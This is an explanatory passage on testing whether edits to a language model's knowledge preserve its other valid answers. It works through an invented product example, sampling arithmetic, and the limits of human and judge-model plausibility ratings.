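As an illustration, suppose an invented company, Orlo, makes lamps, chairs, tables and shelves. It then stops making shelves and starts making desks, so the edit should replace one of four answers. All the counts in this table are invented, with ten samples in each column:

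| Answer | Intended change | Before | After | After, asked for a product other than desks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | Keep | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Chairs | Keep | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Tables | Keep | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelves | Remove | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Desks | Add | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Rugs | Never correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The edit passes the usual tests because desks are now the most common answer and far more common than shelves. Even a test that accepts every correct answer shows no change, because 9 out of 10 samples are correct both before and after the edit.

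The four measures give a different result. Uptake is 70% and rejection is 90%, but retention is only 33%, because only lamps still appear out of the three products the edit should have kept. Spread falls from 3.2 to 1.5.

The last column helps show whether the missing answers were displaced or lost. Chairs return when the question excludes desks, so the new answer had only displaced them. Tables do not return, so they may have been lost. Shelves, the old product, still make up a fifth of the answers, so the model has not fully dropped them.

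Ten samples are too few for firm conclusions. An answer with a probability of 0.1, like tables before the edit, is missing from ten samples 35% of the time. If the counts before the edit reflect the true probabilities, an unedited model would average only about 85% retention in a second batch of ten. A tester should therefore sample the unedited model twice to see how much retention falls by chance. For a 95% chance of seeing an answer at least once, a tester needs 29 samples if its probability is 0.1 and 299 if it is 0.01.

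### When nobody can list the answers

Commonsense questions don't come with a list of acceptable answers, but the model's own answers from before the edit can serve as one. Before editing, a tester can sample many endings for "PersonX is about to get married; as a result, PersonX wants to", ask people which are plausible, and group those that mean the same. Retention is the share of these groups that still appear after the edit. This leaves out plausible endings that the model never gave, but the edit can't have removed those from its usual answers.

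Human ratings are the most direct evidence of plausibility, but they depend on what raters are asked. Hwang and colleagues, for example, accepted endings that were at least sometimes true, which is a lenient standard. Plausibility also depends on culture, so testers should report how often raters disagree. Plausibility ratings don't measure how varied the answers are, so the test also needs a measure of spread.

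Judge models are cheaper, but their quality varies. On the 200 hand-checked examples from Pohl and colleagues, Mistral-7B agreed with the human raters only 63% to 76% of the time, depending on the dataset. Qwen2.5-32B agreed 90% to 96% of the time, slightly more often than string matching, which agreed 88% to 92% of the time. These examples came with expected answers, so a judge could do worse on open-ended endings.

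Even random errors by a judge can hide damage. If a judge is wrong with probability $e$ about plausible and implausible endings alike, and the true share of plausible endings is $p$, it reports

$$p_{\text{judge}} = e + (1 - 2e)\,p$$

Suppose an edit lowers the true share from 90% to 70%. With a judge that has a 10% error rate, the measured share falls from 82% to 66%, or 16 points. With a 35% error rate, the measured fall is only 6 points. People could rate a sample of endings from before and after the edit to estimate the judge's error rate and check whether the edit changed it.

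True-or-false questions can check a particular ending that rarely appears in samples. In the MACE results, the models' verdicts on their own answers changed little as the number of correct answers grew. But the verdicts were worse than agreement between samples at separating correct from incorrect answers. On the full mixture, their AUROC was at most 66.7% when the model was given only its own answer, compared with 75.3% for agreement. Such a test also needs both plausible and implausible statements, since a model that always answers True would otherwise appear to retain everything. Verdicts and completions often disagreed in the tests by Liu and colleagues, so a correct verdict doesn't show that the model still produces the answer in its own writing.
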